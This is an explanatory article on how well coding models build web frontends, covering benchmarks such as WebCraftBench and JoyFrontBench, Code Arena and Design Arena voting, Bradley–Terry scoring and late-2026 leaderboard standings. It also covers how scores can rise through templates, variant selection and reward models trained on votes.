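# How capable coding models are at frontend work, and how well arena scores predict the quality of what they build

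## What does frontend work ask of a model?

Frontend development means building the part of an application that runs in a web browser and that the user sees and operates. Examples include web pages, dashboards, browser games and animations. The rest, the backend, runs on a server, where it typically keeps the database and controls who may log in. Large language models now write whole frontends from a sentence or two of ordinary English, and several public sites rank the models by visitors' votes on the results. It is harder to tell whether a highly ranked model also builds working applications, because of how a web page works.

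Someone who asks a model to "build a budget dashboard" wants to enter what they spend, sort it into categories such as rent and food, move money between categories and see what is left. Short requests like this are normal. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) collected 369 real requests from traffic on an internal Tencent site. Their median length was 105 characters, and 63.4% left part of the specification open. The dashboard request doesn't specify the currency, whether the budget is weekly or monthly, or that the numbers should be saved, so the model has to fill in these details.

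### From the request to a running page

The model writes code in three languages. HTML provides the page's structure and content, CSS its appearance, and JavaScript its interactivity (Kansas State University, *The Document Object Model*). In the dashboard, the HTML contains the form and the table of expenses, the CSS places them side by side and colours an overspent category red, and the JavaScript calculates the totals.

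The browser turns HTML into a tree of objects in memory, called the Document Object Model (DOM), and draws the page from it. Every heading, button and table row is a node in the tree. A program can add, change and remove nodes while the page is open, as MDN, a standard reference for web developers, explains in *Document Object Model (DOM)*. A programmer can also give a node an event handler, a piece of JavaScript that runs when the user clicks or types there. For example, clicking "Add expense" runs a handler that inserts a row into the tree, and the browser redraws the table. The contents of the screen therefore depend on both the original code and everything the user has done since the page loaded.

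The application's state is its memory of what the user has done, here the list of expenses, the chosen category and the half-typed amount. Many projects use a framework, a ready-made body of code, to keep the screen in step with the state. React is the best known. A React page consists of components (the form, the table), each with its own state. React's *State*, a page of its documentation, shows an easy mistake. A picture gallery keeps the number of the current picture in an ordinary variable, and the "Next" button adds one to it. The number goes up but the picture stays the same, because changing an ordinary variable does not trigger a redraw, and any later redraw resets the variable to zero. The programmer needs a state variable, which keeps its value between redraws, and its setter function, which changes the value and triggers a redraw. Someone skimming the faulty version could miss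 the mistake, because the button, the handler and the addition all appear correct.

Before developers release a page, a build tool usually translates the project's files and bundles them. The Vite team, which makes one such tool, says that without bundling, the browser has to make extra network trips because files import other files. The team also says it is hard to make the bundled version behave exactly like the version on the developer's machine. A reference to a missing file can make the build fail for the whole application.

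A coding agent is a language model that writes files, runs commands and continues over many steps until it reports that the job is done. Because the model alone only produces text, it runs inside a harness, a program that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it receives at each step) and decides when it stops. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the harness as a "software scaffold" around the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes one harness's cycle as gathering context, taking action, verifying the result and repeating. For the dashboard, the agent might look through the project folder, write the components, run the build, read an error message, fix the file and build again.

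"Verify" can mean reading the build tool's output or opening the page and entering an expense. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent adds a like button, runs the tests and returns "something it believes works", which a person then has to check. Because the harness shapes so much of how a model verifies its work, *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the model and its harness together as one system. It uses 100 frontend problems drawn from interviews with practitioners at the Chinese retailer JD.com.

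### Four kinds of quality

The delivered dashboard can be good or bad in four respects.

| Aspect | What it means for the dashboard | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Building and loading | The build finishes and the page opens | A missing file leaves the page blank |
| Looks | Layout, type and colour are clear and suit the purpose | The table covers part of the form |
| Response to use | Buttons, fields and menus react | "Add expense" does nothing |
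| Doing what was asked | A person can keep a budget with it | The total is wrong, or entries vanish |

A page that does not load fails at everything else too. If a page does load, success in one row of the table is only weak evidence of success in the others, so some benchmarks score them separately. *WebUIProof* (2026), for example, has separate scores for whether a page builds, how closely it matches the intended look and whether it responds.

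The faults spread across all four rows. For *FullStack-Agent* (2026), researchers sorted by hand a sample of 300 errors from six coding agents. Among the frontend errors, 14.3% were sites that failed to start, 23.7% were components that did not respond, 29.7% were functions that the agent had never written, and 3.0% were wrong colour themes. Stronger recent models rarely stumble at the first step. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on applications that grow request by request, crashes and build errors made up 2.2% of the failed tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, against 13.7 to 17.3% for three other Claude models. More of Fable 5's failures were wrong values and wrong styling. (These are shares of the failures, so they give no idea of how often each model fails.)

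*WebRISE* (2026) shows the sharpest difference between how pages look and how well they work. It tests behaviour through transitions, which are changes a page must make after the user does something, such as lowering the total when an item is removed. On tasks that gave a text request with an outline of the layout, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality and GPT-5.5 scored 83.3. But GPT-5.5 got 64.4% of the transitions right, about four times Qwen's 15.5%.

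The most obvious interaction fault is a control that does nothing. In an audit of 12 systems for *VISTA* (2026), 90.1% of the scored web applications had at least one control that showed no reaction when tried. This figure does not distinguish minor faults from those that block the whole application. A control can also react without updating everything it should. In a shopping cart from *WebRISE*, when the user unticks the only selected item, the tick disappears but the price does not change and the checkout button remains active.

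### A page that looks finished

Suppose the agent delivers a handsome dashboard. The user enters 900 dollars for rent and clicks "Save". A new row appears, the total changes and a green message confirms that the expense is saved. The next morning the table is empty. The handler behind the button could look like this:

```js
function saveExpense() {
  expenses.push(readForm());
  drawTable(expenses);
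  message.textContent = "Saved";
  // missing: localStorage.setItem("expenses", JSON.stringify(expenses));
}
```

The working lines change only the memory of the open page, which the browser discards when the page reloads or closes. To last, the list has to be saved on a server or in storage that the browser keeps. According to MDN's *Window* page on `localStorage`, data there has no expiry date, whereas the similar `sessionStorage` empties when the page closes. If an agent used `sessionStorage`, the dashboard would keep the list after a reload but lose it once the page was closed, so a tester who only reloaded the page would pass it.

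In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) call such faults silent behavioural failures, in which the application runs and looks plausible but the user's information never reaches where it should go. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial app builder Lovable each make four applications in four scripted stages, then checked the results by hand against expectations written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every system and every application. Lovable's scheduler for workshop speakers lost the speakers and the schedule after a reload. The image galleries from all three systems saved the user's favourites by position on the page, so after a reload the favourites were different pictures. Twelve applications are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to show that the fault is not limited to one model.

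A financial dashboard in *JoyFrontBench* is similar to the imagined one and earned 90.48% of the available task score. But a valid money transfer never changed the budget view, and when the tester entered a negative amount, the application made it positive without warning and continued to the confirmation. Qiao and colleagues counted the application as a failure because both faults broke acceptance criteria (observable properties that the delivered application must have) they had marked as mandatory before any model began. This kind of fault is hard to see in an average over many small checks, since the page did nearly everything else right.

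### Why ordinary code tests miss so much

Programmers commonly test code by running a function on a known input and comparing the output with the right answer. Such a test can confirm that the dashboard's adding function returns 940 when given 900 and 40, but the dashboard as a whole is harder to test this way.

Frontend work is hard to test partly because many designs are valid. One agent puts the expense form in a pop-up window, another keeps it on the page, and a third lets the user type straight into the table. A test script that looks for a particular button in a particular place would reject two good dashboards out of three. Liu and colleagues instead write criteria that describe what a user should be able to observe and leave the implementation open. Generating tests from the finished code doesn't solve the problem because, as Vir and colleagues point out, such tests record what the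 code does, which may differ from what it should do. If the dashboard loses its entries, the generated test may check for an empty table.

Many faults also have no visible effect until someone renders the page and uses it. *WatchPoint* (2026) gives wrong CSS, missing elements and broken event handlers as examples, and *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) likewise notes that compiler and terminal output covers neither rendering nor realistic use. Liu and colleagues describe a broken button on the entry page that stops the user from reaching any of the features behind it. The code for those features is all present, so an evaluation that only reads the code would give credit for them.

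However, Vir and colleagues judged that 11 of their 23 failures could be fully checked in the code, without running the application. In their system, a user states a rule by pointing at parts of the interface, such as "clicking this button must store that value", and the program traces the value's path through the code. It caught all 30 faults that they planted in four applications, while the best of three language models caught at most 26. But someone has to state the rules first, and the person who asked for "a budget dashboard" had not stated any.

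### Three ways of measuring, and how they arose

Evaluators mainly use three methods. In a frontend arena, people compare two pages that anonymous models built from the same request and vote for the better one. In a browser test, a script or a browser agent (a model that clicks, types and reads screenshots) operates the running page and checks what happens. In a design comparison, a program or a person judges how closely the rendered page resembles a given picture.

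Comparing the output with a design came early, because the first systems took a picture as input. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with REMAUI, which used hand-written rules to recover a mobile app's interface from a screenshot, and pix2code, which replaced some of those rules with a neural network. These early systems worked on simple or artificial designs. In March 2024, *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) moved the task to real websites. It filtered about 128,000 pages from a large web collection down to 484, gave models a screenshot of each, and asked for HTML and CSS that would reproduce it.

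Since very different code can draw the same page, they compared pictures and left the code aside. One score measured the overall resemblance of the two screenshots, with the text masked out. For the details, a program found the blocks of text in both pictures, paired them up and calculated four more scores:

- the share of the total block area that had a partner in the other picture, which falls when the model leaves something out or invents something;
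- the overlap of characters within each pair;
- the closeness of position, which is 1 minus the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances between the two centres, as fractions of the page;
- the similarity of text colour, by a formula fitted to human vision.

GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 93.0 out of 100 on blocks, 98.2 on text, 85.5 on position and 84.1 on colour. People also compared pages by the older GPT-4V with the originals. They thought 49% of the model's pages could replace the original, but considered the model's page better designed in 64% of cases. Fidelity to a design and popularity with viewers were therefore already different things in 2024. People could answer both questions without clicking anything on the pages.

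Tests of interaction came next. In IWR-Bench (2025), models rebuild an interactive page from a video of someone using it. A visual score of 64.25% was accompanied by a score of 24.39% for interactive function. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite this result in their survey of the field, *Beyond NL2Code*. They attribute the gap to a screenshot capturing only one of the states in which a web interface has to be correct.

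By 2026 the usual task was to build an entire application, and the model usually worked as an agent that could render its own page and revise it. *JoyFrontBench* gives an agent a written specification and up to five hours and 500 steps to deliver a running application with its own sample data. Of the 16 evaluations that Liu and colleagues compare, 14 involve interacting with the page. Two of those 14 are arenas, where visitors interact with the page as they choose. Zhao and colleagues advise reporting arena results separately from tests of how well a model reproduces a page, because they consider preferences a different kind of evidence.

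## How does a frontend arena turn votes into scores, and who leads?

Code Arena is the frontend arena run by Arena, formerly LMArena. It had 391,241 votes on 90 models as of 19 June (Arena, 2026).

### From a request to a vote

If a visitor asks Code Arena for the budget dashboard, the site sends the request to two models and hides their names. Each model works as a coding agent in its own isolated environment. The visitor watches live previews as the models build, and can open the code and use both applications before voting for the better one.

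In its launch post, Arena says it expects voters to consider whether the application does what it should, is clear and responsive, and matches the request, along with design and taste. The leaderboard combines all of this into one score per model. Voters decide how thoroughly to test, so someone who never reloads the page will not notice that a dashboard loses its entries on reload.

The site reveals the models' names right after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out.

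Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires every pair to include at least one publicly available model. New and leading models can come up more often, and the score calculation reweights the votes to compensate. A model joins the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Companies can test unreleased models under codenames. If they later release such a model, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

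Some entries are a model plus a particular harness. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several OpenAI models with the suffix "codex-harness", after the company's coding agent, Codex.

### What changed from WebDev Arena

Arena's earlier site, WebDev Arena, opened in December 2024 and tested a narrower skill. With every request, the site sent a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions requiring the model to act as an expert React engineer and put all the code in one file, using TypeScript (JavaScript with type checks) and Tailwind (a ready-made set of styles). Willison (2024), in *WebDev Arena*, described the site as really a benchmark for React, TypeScript and Tailwind.

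Models also had to fit their answers into a fixed data format, with separate fields for the code, the title and the packages to install. Arena entered the same models with and without this format, and they scored about 13 to 89 points higher without it. By the formula explained below, an 89-point gain turns an even match into one that the model wins 62.5% of the time. Part of a WebDev Arena score therefore depended on how well a model handled the format.

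Some applications did not run because models imported software libraries that did not exist or wrote code that would not compile. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that voters saw these applications anyway. Ties made up 26% of the votes, and in 18% of all votes the voter marked both applications as bad. Many voters just used the sample requests on the front page. When Arena removed the duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the order of the models barely changed.

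Code Arena took over the leaderboard on 12 November 2025, letting models plan, use tools and revise their work instead of returning a single file. Arena reset the scores because the old votes came from a different environment and scoring system. In February 2026 it split the leaderboard between single HTML documents and multi-file React applications. In April it added a board for building pages from images, and in July it added one for full-stack applications, which include a backend.

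### Design Arena's tournaments

Design Arena, a separate site, collects more votes from each request. Four anonymous models answer the same request at the same time, with a fifth in reserve. Design Arena's *Methodology* describes five comparisons: A against B, C against D, the two winners against each other, the two losers against each other, and a tie-breaker. After the first four, one design has two wins, one has two losses, and the other two have one of each, so the tie-breaker decides second place. The tournament ranks all four designs, and each comparison counts as one vote.

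Design Arena marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has enough comparisons, typically 200, whereas Arena requires 1,000 votes. Design Arena also has a category for commercial app builders, where each builder gets one request and no follow-up. For full-stack applications, Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a standard environment in which models can run commands, use a database and publish the result.

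The two sites can disagree about which model is better. On 20 June 2026, Design Arena announced that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had overtaken Claude Fable 5 to lead its board for HTML pages made in a single reply, as IT之家's *超越Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported. A day earlier, Code Arena scored Fable 5 at 1654 and GLM-5.2 at 1593, which means Fable 5 would be expected to win about 59% of votes between them. Both results could be right, because Code Arena lets models use tools and revise their pages.

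### The Bradley–Terry model

Both sites calculate scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a positive number, called its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the chance that A wins is:

```text
P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)
```

The calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together. Design Arena does this by updating each model's estimated strength over repeated rounds. In each round, the new estimate is the model's wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of comparisons between the two models, divided by their combined estimated strength.

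Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and both start with a strength of 1. A's new strength is 60 / (100 / 2) = 1.2, and B's is 40 / (100 / 2) = 0.8. The predicted chance of A winning is now 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 60%, which matches the votes, so another round changes nothing. With many models the calculation takes longer, and Design Arena stops once the strengths have settled to within 0.0001 or after 200 rounds.

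Design Arena then converts each strength into a rating, 400 × log₁₀(strength). The logarithm turns ratios of strength into differences in points. A is 1.5 times as strong as B, which makes a lead of about 70 points. On this scale, the expected win rate depends only on the gap between two scores:

```text
expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))
```

A gap of zero gives 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

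The method can also compare models that were never paired in a vote. If B also beats C in 60 of 100 votes, A is about 141 points ahead of C and should win 69% of the votes between them. This assumes that a single strength score for each model explains every result, so the prediction could be wrong if C is good at exactly the requests that A handles badly.

The same gap appeared in the real standings of 22 November 2026. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's leaderboards from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reprinted them. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1824 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 17th with 1683. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 1766. Fable 5.2's advantage over both is modest, since it should win about 69% of decided votes against Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 58% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

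The meaning of an expected win rate depends on how ties are counted. Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side, a common approach, when it compared win rates for different kinds of request in WebDev Arena. If the score calculation does the same and 26% of votes are ties, an expected win rate of 58% means that Fable 5.2 wins about 45% of votes against GPT-6.2 Astra and loses about 29%.

### When is a lead real?

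Each score has a margin of error because only a limited number of people have voted. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source program behind LMArena's leaderboard, calculates this margin as a 95% confidence interval. On 22 November, Fable 5.2 scored 1824 ±16 (1808 to 1840) and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1819 ±11 (1808 to 1830). Claude Opus 5.5's range lies inside Fable 5.2's, so the votes did not establish which model people preferred.

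Fable 5.2 clearly led GPT-6.2 Astra (1766 ±15). The gap was roughly 58 points, or ±22 with the two models' margins combined, which gives Fable 5.2 an expected win rate of 55% to 61% against Astra.

Arena also uses the intervals to give each model a "rank spread", the range of places it could hold. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could each be first or second. Claude Sonnet 5.5, listed third at 1772 ±9, could be third to ninth among the top ten.

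More votes narrow the margin around a score, but slowly. On the HTML leaderboard of 24 February, Arena (2026) gave one model a margin of ±33 from 419 votes and another a margin of ±10 from 8,081 votes. The second model had 19 times as many votes, and its margin was about a third as wide.

The scores of new models therefore deserve some caution. On 15 November, IT之家 listed Fable 5.2 at 1838 ±21 from 1,215 votes. A week later its score was 14 points lower, which is within the original margin. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings can make a newer model look stronger than it is when some models have many more comparisons than others. Arena-Rank includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with fewer votes fairly.

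These margins account only for chance variation in which votes came in. If most voters shared a bias, more votes would make the score more precise without removing the bias.

### The standings at the end of November

IT之家 published the following scores for the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. The last column applies the formula above to each model's gap with Fable 5.2.

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Votes | Fable 5.2's expected win rate |
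|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1822 ±15 | 2,159 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1820 ±11 | 5,121 | 50% |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1773 ±9 | 6,973 | 57% |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1769 ±15 | 2,091 | 58% |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1765 ±14 | 2,308 | 58% |
| 6 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1764 ±8 | 9,541 | 58% |
| 7 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1761 ±14 | 2,170 | 59% |
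| 8 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1755 ±14 | 2,336 | 60% |
| 9 | Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1752 ±16 | 1,794 | 60% |
| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 1745 ±9 | 6,737 | 61% |
| 17 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1683 ±9 | 6,207 | 69% |
| 23 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1658 ±6 | 23,561 | 72% |
| 30 | Mimo V2.6 Flash | Xiaomi | 1637 ±7 | 10,215 | 74% |

Two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, share the lead. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token (the unit of text that companies charge for). Only 21 points separate third place from ninth, so the order of those models is largely unsettled. Fable 5.2 has a clearer lead on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which scores agents on longer working sessions and uses a different scale.

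A model's score also depends on how much it is set to reason. Most of the leading models have a setting for this, and the leaderboard lists some of them at more than one setting. On 15 November, Sonnet 5.5 had 1772 points at "xHigh" and 1715 at "High", a 57-point gap that is about the same as Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who picks a model by its rank and then runs it at a lower setting may get noticeably weaker pages.

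### What the visitors ask for

An overall score also averages over very different kinds of work. Arena analysed more than 250,000 requests from five months and sorted them into seven categories:

| Category | Example of a request |
|---|---|
| Design based on a known product or site | A Windows 95 desktop with windows that the user can drag |
| Brand, marketing and information sites | A website with an animation about the sport padel |
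| Data and analytics applications | A tracker for cryptocurrency holdings, with charts |
| Consumer products and platforms | A browser extension that restyles Google Drive |
| Games | Chess with legal moves highlighted |
| Simulations | A graph of a function and its derivatives, with a point to drag |
| Tools for creating and editing content | A colour wheel with a contrast checker |

One request can belong to several categories. Designs based on a known product are the most common, at about 29% of requests, and simulations make up about 15%. The budget dashboard would be a data application.

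Arena also ranks models within each category by applying the same method to that category's votes. When Arena introduced the categories, GPT-5.5 did especially well in games and simulations, and Meta's Muse Spark did so in marketing sites, designs based on known products, and consumer applications. For a team that builds admin panels, the data category is a better guide than the overall table, though it is based on fewer votes.

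The mix of requests is also shifting from games and simulations toward marketing sites, data applications and consumer products. A model that is good at games could therefore lose points overall, even if voters liked its games as much as before.

### Why the same score can mean different things

Leaderboard rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 was first in the week of 13 to 19 July, IT之家 reported. By 15 November it was 19th, and over the next two weeks it fell to 22nd and then 23rd. It fell in those two weeks because other models moved above it, while its own score only went from 1658 to 1659 and back. Alibaba's updated Qwen 3.8 Max entered in fourth place in early September, according to IT之家, and was 20th by late November.

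The top score has also risen quickly. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) listed it at 1518 in December 2025, and Arena (2026) listed it at 1567 on 5 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 raised it to 1654 within two weeks, and by late November it was 1822. If the scale had stayed fixed, the November leader would win about 85% of decided votes against the leader of the previous December, but the scale is set only by the votes and may have shifted.

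The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change its predictions. For the same reason, scores from different leaderboards are not comparable. In the last week of November, Fable 5.2 had 1822 points for frontend work and 1502 on Arena's general text leaderboard, but this does not mean that it builds pages better than it writes.

No particular arena score means that a model builds working applications. If two dashboards both lose the user's entries, a voter can still prefer the better-looking one, and the model that built it gets a full win. If every model became more reliable by the same amount, the gaps between their scores might not change.

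A model's score can also change even if the model stays the same. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, had 1528 points on 5 June and 1505 on 19 June. In those two weeks the leaderboard gained about 38,000 votes and a net five models, with Fable 5 among the newcomers. Because the calculation estimates every model's strength together, votes between two models can shift a third model's score. Comparisons with new opponents can also reveal a weakness that earlier ones did not.

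Scores also depend on which votes Arena counts. On 12 July it recalculated Fable 5's score using only votes from 1 July onwards, so the model's June score of 1654 points and its later scores come from different sets of votes.

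## What do voters reward, and how can a score rise without better work?

A vote shows which page a visitor preferred, but not what the visitor checked first. Recordings of people using the pages provide some of that missing information.

### How long voters use the pages

The most detailed recordings come from *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), where visitors could run code from two anonymous models, click through the result and edit it. The team collected 14,123 conversations over five months from more than 500 internet addresses. About 36% of the requests were for web design and 16% for games. The team also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to contribute votes. Most knew Python well, but only four reported a year or more of experience with JavaScript or TypeScript.

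Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. The average session with a React page lasted 32 seconds and included six clicks and twelve keyboard actions. With the budget dashboard, that is enough for a visitor to judge the layout, add an expense and see the total change, but probably not enough to try a negative amount or move money between categories.

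Voters in Code Arena may be more patient. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu et al., 2026) reports a median of 188 seconds between the end of the models' work and the vote, across 6,858 Code Arena comparisons from July 2026. But the sample includes only votes that took between one and ten minutes, so it leaves out the most hurried voters. In that time, voters also had two websites to compare, each with a median of 1,540 lines of code in 14 files.

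Even after short use, visitors' votes can largely match experts' preferences. Zhuo and colleagues gave 470 of their comparisons to two programmers with more than five years' experience, who did not know which models had written the code. The programmers had to run everything and use it carefully, with up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). However, the programmers were also giving preferences and had no list of required functions to check.

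One recorded conversation from BigCodeArena illustrates how visitors can weigh function and looks. A user asked for an event planner, then tested the form by picking a date and time and typing a placeholder name. After confirming that the form worked, the user called the interface "very boring looking" and asked for more emojis, fun graphics and exciting colours. The user then created another event and checked that it appeared in the list.

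### How much the first screen predicts

Chi and colleagues also measured how well a model could predict people's votes on 3,327 game comparisons from different amounts of evidence. With only the opening screenshot of each game, and no code, the model predicted 64.4% of the votes correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With the first four screenshots from a recording of another model playing, it reached 67.8%, and with 26 screenshots it reached 69.3%. The opening screenshot alone therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement over guessing that the model achieved with 26.

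This result means that a company could predict many votes without knowing whether the game can be finished. It doesn't prove that voters decide by the opening screen, because a model that draws a good title screen may also write a better game, and voters may be responding to that.

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), gives more direct testimony about the appeal of looks. The team had people evaluate generated pages with a rubric, a list of separate things to score, and without one, as arena visitors do. It reports that a good rubric made the evaluators agree more and reduced their tendency to prefer impressive pages that did not work correctly, but it gives no figure for the size of this tendency.

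### Does running the code help?

Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena because people often misjudge code they only read. In their example, two models write photo gallery programs that look equally reasonable as text. When someone runs them, one shows a clean grid of pictures and the other gives a worse result.

The paper's own experiment tested whether seeing the results of running code helps models, rather than people, judge it. Fifteen models predicted the human verdict (A, B or a tie) in the 4,731 comparisons where the conversation had at least two turns and the code had run. Each model judged once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as error logs and screenshots. Thirteen of the fifteen were more accurate with the results. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, apparently because it handled the added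 pictures badly. The gains were mostly smaller for web design than for games and diagrams. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and did not use the pages themselves, so the experiment supports running code before judging it but gives little evidence of how much a judge needs to use a page.

### What experts chose in UI-Bench

Professional designers might vote differently from ordinary visitors, who may be swayed by superficial polish. For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) recruited 194 people with professional experience in design, web development, research or related work to compare websites from ten commercial app builders, such as Lovable, Replit and Vercel's v0. Each builder received the same 30 briefs, except Figma Make, which got shortened versions because of its input limit.

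The experts did not know which builder had made which page. They had to view both pages in full, with left and right assigned at random. They were asked "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" and had to pick one, with no ties allowed. The question was meant to draw out professional standards instead of personal taste.

After 4,075 comparisons, Orchids led with a win rate of 67.5%, followed by Figma Make with 57.1% and Lovable with 54.8%. Replit came last with 38.9%. The order was less certain than these win rates suggest, because only v0 and Replit had rating intervals entirely below that of Orchids.

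Several builders probably used the same underlying models, so Jung and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the builders' instructions, templates, images and later processing. They noticed that weaker builders relied on generic templates, with the same blue button across sites and repetitive grids of cards. Sites from the leading builders had more distinctive type and colour, and more working controls. The experts did not record reasons for their votes, so these are the researchers' impressions.

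UI-Bench was designed to measure visual craft. A third of its briefs asked for applications that save data, but the experts who compared the designs had no task to complete in those applications. Using experts changes whose taste the score measures, but the score still doesn't show whether the applications save data.

### The case of GLM-5.2

Templates can also help a model win. After GLM-5.2 overtook Claude Fable 5 on Design Arena, the site published *How GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 At Website Design*. The site said the model won partly because it avoided common errors and partly because it used page structures that users prefer. It said GLM-5.2's pages looked as if they started from "a beautiful set of starting templates".

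Part of the advantage may have come from ready-made code. According to IT之家, GLM-5.2 used the styling library Tailwind in 91% of sessions, against 57% for Fable 5. Design Arena calculated that GLM-5.2's win rate was 6.0 percentage points higher in sessions where it used outside libraries, such as those for charts and 3D graphics, and credited carefully designed interactions with a gain of only 1.2 points. Neither figure comes from comparing the same page with and without the feature, so GLM-5.2 may just be good at the kinds of requests that call for a chart library.

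The winning pages also had drawbacks that a voter would hardly notice. *Lokales KI-Modell aus China* (Schäfer, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 wrote about 25% more code than Fable 5 and took about twice as long, around 305 seconds. Many of its sites also resembled one another, while Fable 5's were more varied. A voter who sees one page from each model can't tell that the winner uses the same layout for different sites. The UI-Bench experts saw many pages from the same ten builders, so they had more chance to tire of a template.

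GLM-5.2's win still reflects more than decoration. Reliable use of libraries prevents real failures, and a good template is a sensible way to build a simple site. The model also came second in Code Arena, which Willison found impressive because GLM-5.2 cannot take images as input. It therefore could not look at screenshots of its own pages, which makes a layout that already works especially useful to it. But Fable 5 kept its lead in Design Arena's categories for games, data visualisation and 3D design, and GLM-5.2 was only fourth for interface components.

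### Can an arena correct for style?

Arena has a correction of this kind on its text leaderboard, called style control. It adds the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation. In simplified form:

```text
log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B)
                     + c × (length of A − length of B)
```

Strength here is on a logarithmic scale. The calculation estimates both *c* and the strengths from the votes. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, *c* is positive, and a model no longer gains strength just by writing longer answers.

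Correcting scores for style is harder with web pages. A program can count words and headings, but it can't measure an attractive colour scheme or a smooth animation as easily. Lines of code would be a poor substitute, because a dashboard with more working functions also needs more code, so the correction would take away credit the model deserved. Making a page look good is also part of frontend work.

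### Choosing the best of many variants

A company can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised this practice on Arena's text leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena. It reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and argued that companies could publish their best result and hide the others. Arena replied that it published a score only for the model a company released.

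Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a 95% margin of ±16 points, like Claude Fable 5.2's on 22 November. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is then about 8 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be about 13 points too high on average, or 1.5 standard errors. With 27 variants, it will be about 16 points too high. If each variant has only about 400 votes and a margin of ±33, the highest of ten scores will be about 26 points too high.

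Votes cast after the release reduce this error because the variant's earlier luck doesn't carry over to them. Until those votes come in, Arena warns readers with a "preliminary" label.

New votes do not remove the rest of the advantage. Voters may really prefer one of the ten variants, perhaps because it has more animation. That variant will keep its higher score however many people vote, and the score will accurately measure preference. But the company has still selected for whatever visitors notice in a few minutes.

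### How votes become a training signal

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also objected that a few large companies received far more of the arena's data than others and could train their models on it. With enough voting data, a developer can train a model towards voters' preferences without waiting for visitors to choose between variants.

The first step is a reward model, which takes a request and a page and gives the page a number. Chi and colleagues trained theirs on 20,160 earlier votes from Code Arena. The method is again Bradley–Terry, but with a score for each page instead of each model:

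```text
P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))
loss      = −ln P(the page that really won)
```

If page A has a reward of 1 and page B a reward of 0, the predicted chance that A wins is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the voter chose A and 1.31 if the voter chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, and the adjustment is stronger when the voter chose B. After thousands of votes, the reward model has learned whatever features predict the winner. The formula doesn't distinguish a feature that voters valued, such as a clear table, from one that merely tends to accompany it, such as a long style sheet.

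The second step is reinforcement learning. The coding model builds several pages for the same request, and the reward model scores them. A common method, GRPO, then compares each page with the others in its group:

```text
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation
```

Suppose four dashboards receive rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the choices that led to the fourth dashboard more likely and those that led to the first less likely. If the fourth dashboard has a beautiful chart and a "Save" button that doesn't work, training makes both more likely. If all four dashboards lose their entries on reload, that fault doesn't affect the advantages.

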